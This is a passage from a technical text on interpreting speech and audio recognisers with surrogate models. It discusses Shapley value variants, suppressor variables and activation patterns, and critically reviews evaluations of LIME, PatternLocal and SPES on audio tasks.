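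Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the question. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that this replacement causes. They also used real gene measurements to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

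A surrogate's interventional Shapley values inherit any instability in its coefficients. With the least-squares coefficients, they are 0.50 and 0.10 for sample A and 0.20 and 0.40 for sample B. The observational values are much more stable, at 0.310 and 0.290 for A and 0.295 and 0.305 for B, but only because they are nearly tied whatever the recogniser does. A chart of Shapley values therefore needs to be labelled as interventional or observational. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that every such study report this choice, among others.

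The choice of version also affects how to read Rautenberg and colleagues, who concluded from the wide spread of their Shapley values that the 64-number voice representation isn't compact. They used recordings of 300 German speakers, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. Simple linear regression predicted average pitch with an $R^2$ of 0.95, almost as well as their best models. Predictions of hoarseness and nasality were hardly better than guessing.

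KernelSHAP, the method used to estimate the Shapley values, assumes that features are independent or nearly so and in practice computes interventional Shapley values, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) explains. The values therefore show which of the 64 numbers the pitch predictor used. If some of these numbers are correlated, a predictor with a ridge-type penalty would spread its weight over them even if a few were enough to predict pitch. A lasso predictor would make the pitch information look more concentrated. Predicting pitch from small subsets of the numbers would directly test how widely the information is spread.

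### Refitting on resampled speech

Fitting the surrogate many times on different samples at least shows how unstable its coefficients are. *The Joint Effects of Acoustic and Linguistic Markers for Early Identification* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this with classifiers that detect mild cognitive impairment from conversations. The acoustic classifier had 468 features derived from MFCCs, many of them probably correlated, for only a few dozen people. Tang and colleagues used an elastic net because the lasso's solution isn't unique, and refitted their models on 100 random splits of the data. For each feature, they took the interval from zero to its coefficient in each split, then found the part that all 100 intervals shared. A coefficient that varies between 0.2 and 0.5 has an overlap of 0.2, and one that changes sign has none. Most of the weights for word categories overlapped across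 the splits.

To test how stable a speech surrogate's coefficients are, the analyst should resample whole recordings or speakers rather than individual frames. Neighbouring frames are so alike that leaving out random ones barely changes the data, so the coefficients would look more stable than they are.

Averaging the refits can't recover information that the recordings don't contain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning without ties. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 datasets and recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features equal importance. Their argument concerns models that change with each retraining. When the recogniser is fixed and only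 the surrogate changes, the question of which band the recogniser uses has a definite answer, and an analyst can look for it by changing one band at a time.

Stable coefficients can still be wrong. In the example with an unused band, ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.1n$ would give that band a coefficient near 0.19 in every large sample. Resampling measures how much the coefficients vary between samples, so it does not detect an error that the penalty causes in every sample.

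### Natural speech or independent changes

These remedies leave the inputs unchanged. The alternative is to break the correlation by changing bands independently, as local surrogates do with random masks and reverse correlation does with noise. The coefficients are then well determined, but they describe how the recogniser responds to sounds that may not occur in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this problem with an example in which two correlated features vary independently and many of the test points lie well outside the training data.

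If the levels of two frequency bands are standardised and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.32. The levels are therefore within 0.95 of each other in 99.7% of natural sounds. If the analyst draws the two levels independently, they differ by more than that in half of the sounds. A surrogate fitted to independently drawn sounds mostly describes how the recogniser extrapolates beyond natural sounds.

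Natural speech has the opposite limitation, because the two bands vary closely together. A recogniser with the score $0.6x_1$ and one with the score $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$ differ by only $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with about 0.6 for the scores themselves. Training on natural speech therefore does little to favour one over the other, and it is hard to distinguish them with a surrogate fitted to such speech. Someone who will only use the recogniser on similar speech may not need to know which it is, and can report the summed effect of the two bands. But a telephone line, a filter or narrow-band noise can change one band without the other, and then the two recognisers behave differently.

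As a compromise, the analyst can shift each band of a natural recording by a small, independent random amount. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bands' levels differ by more than 0.95 in only about 2.5% of the altered sounds. Regressing the change in the score on these shifts recovers the weights of a linear recogniser exactly. For a nonlinear recogniser, it gives roughly the average slope around natural speech, which may not predict what happens when a telephone line removes a band completely.

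## Bands that get large weights without carrying information

A surrogate can match the recogniser perfectly, with precise coefficients on a common scale, and still give a large weight to a band that contains none of the target sound. This happens when the band helps to cancel noise in another band. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Whether it counts as important depends on what the analyst means by importance.

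### Subtracting the hum

Suppose a recogniser has to judge how much energy a vowel has, in a room with an electrical hum. Band 1 picks up the vowel's energy $s$ plus the hum $d$. Band 2 lies where the vowel has no energy, so it picks up only the hum:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The energies here are on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, because the energies of unrelated sounds roughly add and their logarithms don't. All values are deviations from their averages, and the vowel and the hum vary independently. The recogniser can recover the vowel's energy exactly by subtracting band 2 from band 1, so it gives band 1 a weight of 1 and band 2 a weight of −1.

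Let the variance be 1 for the vowel and 4 for the hum. The variance of band 1 is then 5, and its covariance with band 2 is 4. Least squares finds the same weights from the data:

$$w = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, s) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Band 1 alone explains $1^2/(5\times 1)$, or 20%, of the vowel's variance. Band 2 alone explains none, but together they explain all of it.

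The weight of −1 correctly describes what band 2 adds once band 1 is known. If band 1 is 3 above its average, the vowel is 2 above average when the hum is 1 above its own average, and average when the hum is 3 above. The weight is not an estimation error of the kind that correlated bands cause, so more recordings wouldn't change it. But it doesn't show that vowels of this kind have little energy in band 2. A suppressor can also have the largest weight. If band 2 picked up the hum at only half strength, cancelling it would take a weight of −2.

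Recognisers that take log energies could correct for volume in a similar way, since turning up a recording adds the same number of decibels to every band. A band that varies only with the volume could serve as a reference level for the others. Background noise in the frames before a word could serve as a reference for the frames that follow. A large weight on silent frames might therefore mean that the recogniser uses them to measure and subtract the noise, rather than that it has learned a fault in the dataset, as the Alzheimer's detector had.

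Named measurements can also act as suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a medical marker whose normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both, but a model can diagnose it better by correcting for sex. Pitch could have the same role in a vowel recogniser, because speakers with higher voices tend to have higher formants. It might get a large weight even if pitch alone carried almost no information about the vowel.

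### Activation patterns

The standard correction comes from brain research, where people train linear classifiers to tell mental states apart and then read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue. They distinguish backward models, which compute a signal from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the signal appears in the measurements. A classifier is a backward model, so its weights don't give the surgeon the right map, which has to come from a forward model.

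To convert one into the other, they write each feature as a multiple of the linear model's output $\hat s = \sum_j w_j x_j$, plus a remainder:

$$x_j = a_j\,\hat s + \varepsilon_j$$

They require the remainder to be uncorrelated with the output. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s$ and averaging then removes the remainder and leaves

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a = \frac{C\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

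The numbers $a_j$ form the activation pattern. In the hum example the output is the vowel itself, with variance 1, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Band 1 rises by one unit when the vowel does, and band 2 doesn't change.

The formula assumes a linear model and features with zero mean. It gives a unique answer for any such model, but describes the model's output, which may differ from the true signal. Suppose a recogniser subtracts only half the hum, with weights of 1 and −0.5. Its output is $s + 0.5d$, and its activation pattern is 1.5 for band 1 and 1 for band 2. Band 2 now has a large positive value despite its negative weight, because the output still rises with the hum. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a model recovers the signal before interpreting its pattern.

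The pattern for a least-squares surrogate can be computed without the surrogate, because multiplying the surrogate's weights by $C$ gives the covariance of each band with the recogniser's output. Activation patterns therefore remove credit from a band that the recogniser uses only to cancel noise but, like Pinto and colleagues' averages and PC-VIR, give credit to an unused band that is correlated with a used one.

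Even with uncorrelated bands, patterns and weights can rank features differently. Haufe and colleagues write that people can interpret weights directly when the features are uncorrelated, but the features must also have equal variances, because the pattern for uncorrelated features is proportional to $w_j\sigma_j^2$. For the earlier recogniser with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 1 and 10 dB, the pattern is 0.4 for band 1 and 8 for band 2. When the score is one unit higher, band 1 is on average 0.4 dB higher and band 2 is 8 dB higher, but this doesn't mean band 2 is twenty times as important.

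### Simulations with a known answer

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors in an 8 × 8 grid. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The mixture was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They trained logistic regressions on 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal.

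| What they compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso-type penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge-type penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each sensor with the class | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Penalties helped, but all the classifiers still gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. Refitting a speech surrogate on resampled recordings would likewise fail to reveal a suppressor, a band that gets a large weight without carrying information.

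The covariance of each sensor with the class did as well as the activation patterns, as expected, because the two are proportional for least squares and should be close for these classifiers. The correlation did worse because it divides by each sensor's standard deviation, which the distractor had made large in the upper left corner.

Wilming and colleagues turned the same layout into a benchmark for explanation methods. They again made 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels, and used 800 images from each for training and 200 for validation. They varied the share of the signal from 0 to 8% and divided the rest equally between distractor and noise. At 8%, linear classifiers separated the classes almost perfectly. The researchers then used the area under the curve to measure how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the others.

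LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure how much performance drops all levelled off at about 0.6, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. The methods ranked similarly on a second score, which gives little penalty for missing signal pixels.

These results show that people shouldn't use LIME to locate a signal, but not that LIME misdescribed the classifiers. The classifiers were linear and gave weight to the distractor pixels, so a method that reported their weights exactly would have scored lower for doing so. The benchmark also favours activation patterns by design, because its correct answer is the set of pixels that covary with the class. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that the scores apply to other data, and they recommend simulations with realistic data from each field.

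### How common the problem is in recorded brain signals

Both simulations had a strong distractor built in. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, asked how often weights mislead when the background activity is real. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes in one epilepsy patient, kept 38 good channels, cut the recording into trials, and labelled each trial A or B at random. They added an artificial signal to the A trials, varying its strength and the number of channels that received it. A channel counted as a false positive if it ranked high in a classifier's weights but had received no added signal.

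Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda tested a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, and a related method that favours using few channels. Both produced false positives when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. Channels without a signal seldom ranked among the top ten. Simple tests of one channel at a time produced some false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes show where the signal is, but that it isn't easy to know in advance when they will.

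This is evidence against assuming that large weights are usually misleading. But the result depends on how much noise the channels share, which the study didn't vary. The study also added signals regardless of a channel's position and used background from a single patient.

The benefit of a strong signal may not extend to surrogates fitted by least squares. A support vector machine penalises large weights, so it gains little from cancelling noise once it can separate the classes by a wide margin. Least squares cancels whatever noise it can, and in the hum example its weights are 1 and −1 however strong the vowel is. Neighbouring speech bands share a lot of variation, so the conditions for suppression are probably common in speech. These brain recordings can't show how often recognisers exploit those conditions.

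### Other measures of importance for the hum band

Other popular explanation methods usually have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the results of many methods for a two-feature classifier in which one feature only helps to cancel noise. The table shows the results of several of these methods for the hum example, assuming normally distributed energies. The Shapley values are for a recording in which the vowel is 1 above average and the hum is 2 above.

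| Measure | Band 1 | Band 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the average replaces the band | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the band across recordings | 10 | 8 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of $R^2$, refitting the model for each set of bands | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
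| Standard deviation of the expected output, given the band | 0.45 | 0 |

The observational Shapley value gives band 2 a value of 0.2, even though it takes correlations into account. Knowing only the hum in band 2 leaves the expected output at zero, but learning the hum when band 1 is already known raises the expected output from 0.6 to 1. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0 and 0.4.

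In their own example, Wilming and colleagues found that LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to the suppressor. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that alters the decision. For a vowel one unit above average, the smallest change that brings the recogniser's output back to zero lowers band 1 by 0.5 and raises band 2 by 0.5, which someone could read as advice to add hum.

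The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the covariances in the data. One is the feature importance ranking measure, shown in the last row of the table. Another plots the average output at each value of a feature. A third is a version of the $R^2$ shares that uses one fitted model throughout, and it would assign shares of 1 and 0 to the bands. But these zeros depend on the simple linear setting. Wilming and colleagues note that the plots of average output can mislead when features interact, as in a recogniser that needs two bands together.

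### A correction for local surrogates

A nonlinear recogniser has no single set of weights to convert. PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, applies the conversion to a local surrogate instead. The analyst first fits a surrogate around one input, for example with LIME. They then apply its weights to real training examples, count those near the input more heavily, and regress each feature on the surrogate's output. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the result is

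$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the surrogate's output and "near" means that the covariance and variance use the closeness weights. Using the surrogate's output instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model.

The paper's small example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. An ideal classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its slopes for the three features are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. For an input with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the local weights are therefore −1, 1 and 2, so $x_3$, which contains only the distractor, has the largest weight. The paper's derivation converts these weights to a pattern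 proportional to −1, 1 and 0.

That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method weights examples by their closeness to the input being explained. Within a small, round neighbourhood of that input, the features vary almost independently, so the conversion returns something close to the original weights. Suppose the signals have variance 1, the distractor has variance 4, and the closeness weights follow a normal curve. With a standard deviation of 10, the pattern is proportional to −0.92, 0.92 and 0.07, so the distractor's value is close to zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is proportional to −0.28, 0.28 and 0.44, and the distractor still has the largest value. An analyst who wants a very local explanation may therefore get hardly any correction.

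Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two sets of images in which they knew the informative pixels. One set hid Tetris shapes in noise, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of the task. They trained neural networks to at least 90% accuracy and measured how far each method's importance scores would have to move across the image to match the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes could move and rotate. In a further test, its advantage over LIME grew as a larger share of the noise was correlated between pixels, as expected if the method removes suppressors.

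But for moving shapes in correlated noise, two simple edge detectors did as well or better. These filters mark sharp outlines without using the network, so a good score on this task doesn't require a faithful explanation.

The other set contained brain scans with artificial lesions, and the explanations scored large patches of each image. The table gives the distance between the importance scores and the lesions as a share of the largest possible distance, so lower is better.

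| Method | All patches or pixels | Only those with importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

Without the cut-off, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and much worse than integrated gradients, which contradicts the paper's claim that it consistently outperformed existing methods. It came first only after the cut-off was applied. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the figure for integrated gradients varied widely between images. Part of the error is unavoidable because the patches didn't follow the outlines of the lesions.

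The researchers also chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers on separate validation images. Nobody could do that for a recogniser whose important bands are unknown, and the choice of neighbourhood width matters especially here.

PatternLocal would also be difficult to apply to speech because, according to Gjølbye and colleagues, it needs some alignment between examples. Frequency bands line up across recordings, but the third tenth of a second may contain /s/ in one recording of "see" and the vowel in another. The features would also have to be measured values, such as a band's average level. LIME's usual features, which record whether each component is present, wouldn't work because every component is present in every intact recording, so the features have no covariance with anything.

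### Whether the recogniser's hum band is important

*Explainable AI needs formalization* requires an important feature to be associated with the true target, a requirement that goes back to Wilming and colleagues. They argue that people told that a feature is important assume it is related to what is being predicted. A doctor who knew that a suppressor was unrelated to the disease might reject a good model for using it.

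Haufe and colleagues call this requirement the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of explanations, including checking models, finding new scientific relationships and choosing what to change in the world. More broadly, they object that methods such as LIME have no definition of a correct answer apart from whatever the algorithm outputs. They want researchers to state the problem first, define a correct explanation, and then test methods on data with known answers.

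The opposing view is that an explanation of a recogniser should describe the recogniser. The sensitivity axiom, which Haufe and colleagues attribute to Sundararajan and colleagues, the developers of integrated gradients, formalises this view. It states that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have nonzero importance. The hum recogniser subtracts band 2, so changing only band 2 changes its output. Assigning band 2 zero importance would therefore violate the axiom, and a surrogate that gave it no weight would be unfaithful to the recogniser.

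Haufe and colleagues question whether a model that removes a feature's influence "uses" the feature. In the hum example, the output equals the vowel and is statistically independent of band 2. If the hum gets louder, both bands rise and the output stays the same. One could reasonably say that the recogniser ignores the hum, which it does by giving weight to band 2.

The disagreement largely disappears once the questions are specific:

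| Question about band 2 | Answer for the hum recogniser |
|---|---|
| Does its level indicate how strong the vowel is? | No |
| Does the output change if a filter raises band 2 alone by one unit? | Yes, it falls by 1 |
| Does the output change if the hum in the room gets louder? | No |
| Would a linear recogniser without band 2 do worse? | Yes, it would explain 20% of the vowel's variance instead of all of it |

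A phonetician who wants to know which bands contain the vowel's energy can find out from the activation pattern. An engineer planning to use the recogniser over the telephone needs to know what happens when a filter changes one band. If the telephone line removed band 2 but left the hum in band 1, the output would become $s + d$, and its error would have four times the variance of the vowel. Discarding band 2 because its value in the activation pattern is zero would cause the same error.

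Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence a model can help with debugging. They object that correlated features can't change independently in the data the model was built for, so changing one at a time gives limited insight into the model's normal behaviour. This objection is weaker when telephone lines or filters change some correlated bands without the others.

The association requirement excludes only features with no relation to the target. In speech it may exclude few bands, because nearly every band's level probably differs at least slightly between phonemes. Suppose a tenth of the vowel's energy leaks into band 2, so that $x_2 = 0.1s + d$. The best weights become 1.11 and −1.11, and the activation pattern becomes 1 and 0.1. Band 2 now meets the requirement, although the recogniser still uses it almost entirely to cancel the hum. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge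 that it isn't clear what importance such a feature should have.

### The recogniser's use of a band or the surrogate's

So far, the recogniser itself has subtracted the hum, but a surrogate can include this subtraction even when the recogniser doesn't perform it. Suppose the recogniser measures the vowel in a third band, which the hum doesn't reach, and the analyst fits a surrogate that contains only bands 1 and 2. The recogniser's output is still $s$, so least squares gives these bands weights of 1 and −1, with a fidelity of 1, even though the recogniser uses neither. The same could happen with a recogniser that takes the raw waveform and relies on details that band energies don't capture.

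Neither fidelity nor the activation pattern can distinguish this case from real noise cancelling, since both depend only on the bands and the recogniser's outputs, which are identical. Changing band 2 by itself and running the recogniser again does distinguish them:

| What the recogniser does | Surrogate's weight for band 2 | Change in output when band 2 alone rises by 1 | Activation pattern for band 2 |
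|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the hum | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Measures the vowel in another band | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts half the hum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Local surrogates routinely make such changes, so LIME gives a near-zero coefficient to a band that the recogniser ignores. A clearly nonzero coefficient for band 2 then means the recogniser responds to that band, at least in the altered sounds.

The coefficient's size also depends on the recording. If the fill content is the band's average, the hum recogniser's LIME coefficient for band 2 is the average hum minus the hum in the recording. The coefficient is −2 in a recording where the hum is 2 above average, and 0 in one with average hum. An analyst who looked only at the first recording might take the hum band for evidence against the vowel, and one who looked only at the second would miss the noise cancelling. An analyst could test whether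 the recogniser is subtracting noise by running it on recordings with different amounts of hum and checking whether the coefficient changes while the output doesn't.

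## Tests of surrogate explanations on speech and other audio

The examples so far show how a surrogate's coefficients can misrepresent feature importance, but not how often they do so with real recognisers. Researchers have tested explanations of audio models for plausibility, faithfulness and stability. An explanation is stable if repeating it under similar conditions gives the same result. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a program that always marked the loudest tenth of a second would be perfectly stable and often plausible, even though it never ran the recogniser.

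### Finding a phoneme in a sentence

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested LIME on a phoneme recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit. They used one sentence that all 630 speakers in TIMIT read aloud. Linguists had marked where each phoneme in the recordings begins and ends, so they could check whether LIME ranked a phoneme's own audio segment above the others.

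For each altered recording, Wu and colleagues overwrote random segments with zeros and aligned the new transcription with the original one. They recorded a 1 if the phoneme was still in its place and a 0 if not. A linear model with one coefficient per segment then predicted these ones and zeros. They tried three versions:

- Basic LIME used TIMIT's hand-marked segments, which last 78 milliseconds on average, and removed them anywhere in the sentence.
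- Windowed LIME used the same segments, but each altered recording had gaps only inside a short window, which moved along the sentence.
- Equal-segment LIME kept the window and cut the recording into equal segments of 70 milliseconds.

| Version | Phoneme's segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five | In the top three by random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40% | 62% | 67% | 6% |
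| Windowed | 49% | 76% | 83% | 9% |
| Equal segments | 86% | 96% | 97% | 12% |

All three versions did far better than chance. According to Wu and colleagues, the window helps because distant segments seldom affect a phoneme. The window also leaves most of the recording intact, so the altered recordings stay closer to ordinary speech.

The jump from 49% to 86% is harder to interpret, because the scoring became easier. Nearly 40% of the hand-marked phonemes overlap more than one equal segment, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of these ranked high enough. Having two targets instead of one would help a random ranking only a little, but LIME's mistakes are probably not random, and many may fall right next to the phoneme. For example, TIMIT labels the closure and the burst of a /d/ separately. Suppose the closure lasts 50 milliseconds and the burst 20. If LIME ranks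 the closure first when explaining the burst, that counts as a mistake with hand-marked segments. But a single 70-millisecond segment can contain both, so the same evidence would count as a success. The higher score may therefore partly reflect less precise answers.

A more basic problem is that the test checks explanations against the phoneme's position, and the recogniser may have used something else. The neighbouring vowel carries traces of a consonant, and a recogniser can also learn which phonemes tend to follow each other. If it relied on the vowel after the /d/, a faithful explanation would rank the vowel first and the test would mark it wrong. A program that looked up TIMIT's labels would score 100% without examining the recogniser. The test therefore measures plausibility, and basic LIME's 40% doesn't mean that the other 60% of its explanations were unfaithful.

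Wu and colleagues also used windowed LIME to study a common mistake, in which the recogniser output the vowel of "boot" instead of the vowel of "bird". The top segments for women lay near the start of the sentence, while two of the top three for men lay near the end. The mistake occurs at two places in the sentence, and 64% of the women's cases but only 47% of the men's were at the earlier place. LIME showed where the mistakes happened, which the researchers could have learned by counting them, but not what in the sound caused them.

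### Frequencies that match expectations

All of those coefficients belong to time segments, but *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* presents EmoLIME, which gives coefficients to frequency bands of speech. Its surrogates imitate emotion classifiers and have one coefficient for each of eight equal bands between 0 and 8 kHz.

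In a German sentence spoken happily, the classifier based on wav2vec 2.0 had larger coefficients on the high bands. The researchers thought this matched intuition, because happy speech tends to be high-pitched. But pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and the paper gives typical ranges of 90 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. Both are well within the lowest band, which runs up to 1,000 Hz. A large coefficient at 5 kHz concerns the voice's timbre or hissing sounds, and a high-pitched speaker needn't have more energy there. The match is therefore weak evidence even that the explanation is plausible. The researchers didn't test whether the classifier depended most on the bands with the largest coefficients. Eight bands allow only 256 masks, so they could have run them all.

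*Echoes of Phonetics* compares explanations with phonetics much more carefully, though its explanations don't come from a fitted surrogate. Fucci and colleagues took 2,191 TIMIT recordings that their recogniser transcribed without error and checked how often the most influential 3% of the spectrogram included the frequencies phoneticians use to identify each sound.

| Sound and frequency | Men | Women |
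|---|---|---|
| Vowels, first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Vowels, second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh", spectral peak | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| /f/, spectral peak | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| /t/, peak of the burst | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| /p/, peak of the burst | 22.1% | 22.0% |

The pattern makes phonetic sense, because the first two formants largely determine which vowel a listener hears, while /f/ has a flat spectrum without a definite peak. However, the figures should be compared with chance. The influential points for a word lie mostly within that word, so the map may cover much more than 3% of the frequency range while the word is being spoken. If it covered 20% during an /f/, a match of 20.3% would be no better than chance.

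A low match also has two possible explanations. The method may have missed the relevant frequencies, or the recogniser may identify /f/ from other cues. Fucci and colleagues favour the second and suggest that the recogniser compensates for sounds without clear peaks. Comparing the maps with phonetics can't settle which is right, because it doesn't separately test whether the recogniser depends on the peak.

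### Finding the part that flipped a prediction

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires some independent knowledge of what drove the prediction. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) had this knowledge because they caused the predictions themselves. Their model detects singing in music and resembles the one Mishra and colleagues used in their study of fill content.

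The tests used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. A program created them by adjusting a recording's waveform or spectrogram step by step towards the wrong answer, with a penalty for large changes. LIME was then used to explain the wrong answer, with the spectrogram divided into 20 blocks (five time segments by four frequency ranges) and 8,192 masks per explanation. Removed blocks were set to the average value.

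In a preliminary test, Praher and colleagues took spectrograms of audio without singing and drew visible shapes on them until the detector reported singing. LIME's top three blocks matched the drawings and fidelity was relatively high, which, taken alone, gave good reason to trust the method.

With the subtle changes, LIME did much worse. For each excerpt, Praher and colleagues took LIME's top three blocks and copied only the changes in those blocks into the original recording. If these blocks had caused the wrong answer, the copied changes should have been enough to bring it back. They often weren't:

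| Change in the detector's answer | Waveform altered | Spectrogram altered |
|---|---|---|
| From "no singing" to "singing" | 53% | 41% |
| From "singing" to "no singing" | 21% | 32% |

Choosing the blocks with the largest changes restored the wrong answer more often than choosing by coefficient, for almost any number of blocks. A real user wouldn't know the changes and so couldn't choose this way, but the result shows that better choices existed. Copying every block with a positive coefficient restored the wrong answer in 44 to 91% of cases, depending on the type of change, compared with 55 to 99% when the same number of blocks was chosen by size of change.

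The clearest result comes from excerpts in which changing a single block was enough to change the model's prediction. Praher and colleagues changed only that block and checked whether LIME ranked it as the most important. It did in fewer than half of the excerpts overall, compared with 5% for random guessing. Average fidelity was only slightly higher when LIME ranked the right block first than when it didn't, and the two ranges overlapped too much for a user to tell from fidelity whether an explanation was right.

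These failures don't necessarily mean that LIME misdescribed the detector. LIME measures the effect of a block's content compared with the fill content, whereas the test concerns its effect compared with the original recording. For a detector with a linear score, each coefficient is the sum of what the block contributed before the change and what the change added. Suppose a score above zero means singing, and only block B has changed:

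| Recording | Contribution of block A | Contribution of block B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −3 | −1 (no singing) |
| Altered | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 (singing) |

LIME's coefficients for the altered recording would be 2 and −1.5, which are exactly right for this detector, and fidelity would be 1. But LIME ranks block A first, and block B, which caused the wrong answer, appears to count against that answer. If the analyst used the original recording as the fill content, the coefficients would be 0 and 1.5, and LIME would correctly rank block B first.

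It isn't clear how many of the failures have this cause, because Praher and colleagues tried only zeros, the minimum and the average as fill values. The detector is also nonlinear, so LIME could have made other errors. Whatever the cause, a user who asked which part of the recording had fooled the detector would usually have received the wrong answer.

### Deleting what the explanation marks

Another test of faithfulness is to delete the parts of a sound that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the recogniser fails. In *SPES*, Fucci and colleagues apply this test to a method that fits no surrogate. They group neighbouring points of the spectrogram with similar energy into patches, 400 to 600 per second of sound. They then replace about half of the patches at random with zeros, which in their normalised spectrograms equal the recording's average energy, and repeat this 20,000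 times. Each time, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the recogniser's probabilities for a token change. A patch's score is the average divergence over the runs in which it was zeroed.

Although nobody fits a linear model here, the ranking is the same as a surrogate's would be. Let $r$ be the divergence, $z_j$ be 1 when patch $j$ is present and 0 when it is missing, and $S_j$ be the patch's score, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid z_j = 0]$. If an analyst fits LIME to $r$ with equal weights, no penalty and enough masks, the coefficient is

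$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid z_j = 0] = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - S_j\big)$$

because each patch is present half the time. The patch with the highest score therefore has the most negative coefficient, meaning that keeping it does most to preserve the original output. This holds for one division of the spectrogram into patches. SPES averages over three divisions, but using only one hardly changed the results.

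For the deletion test, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 5% of each spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on, and measured the share of words the recogniser got wrong at each step. A good ranking makes errors rise early, which gives a larger area under the error curve.

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 |
| SPES with one division into patches | 92.22 |
| SPES with a fixed grid instead of energy-based patches | 90.73 |
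| SPES with the token's own probability instead of the divergence | 87.44 |
| Masking single points of the spectrogram | 71.39 |
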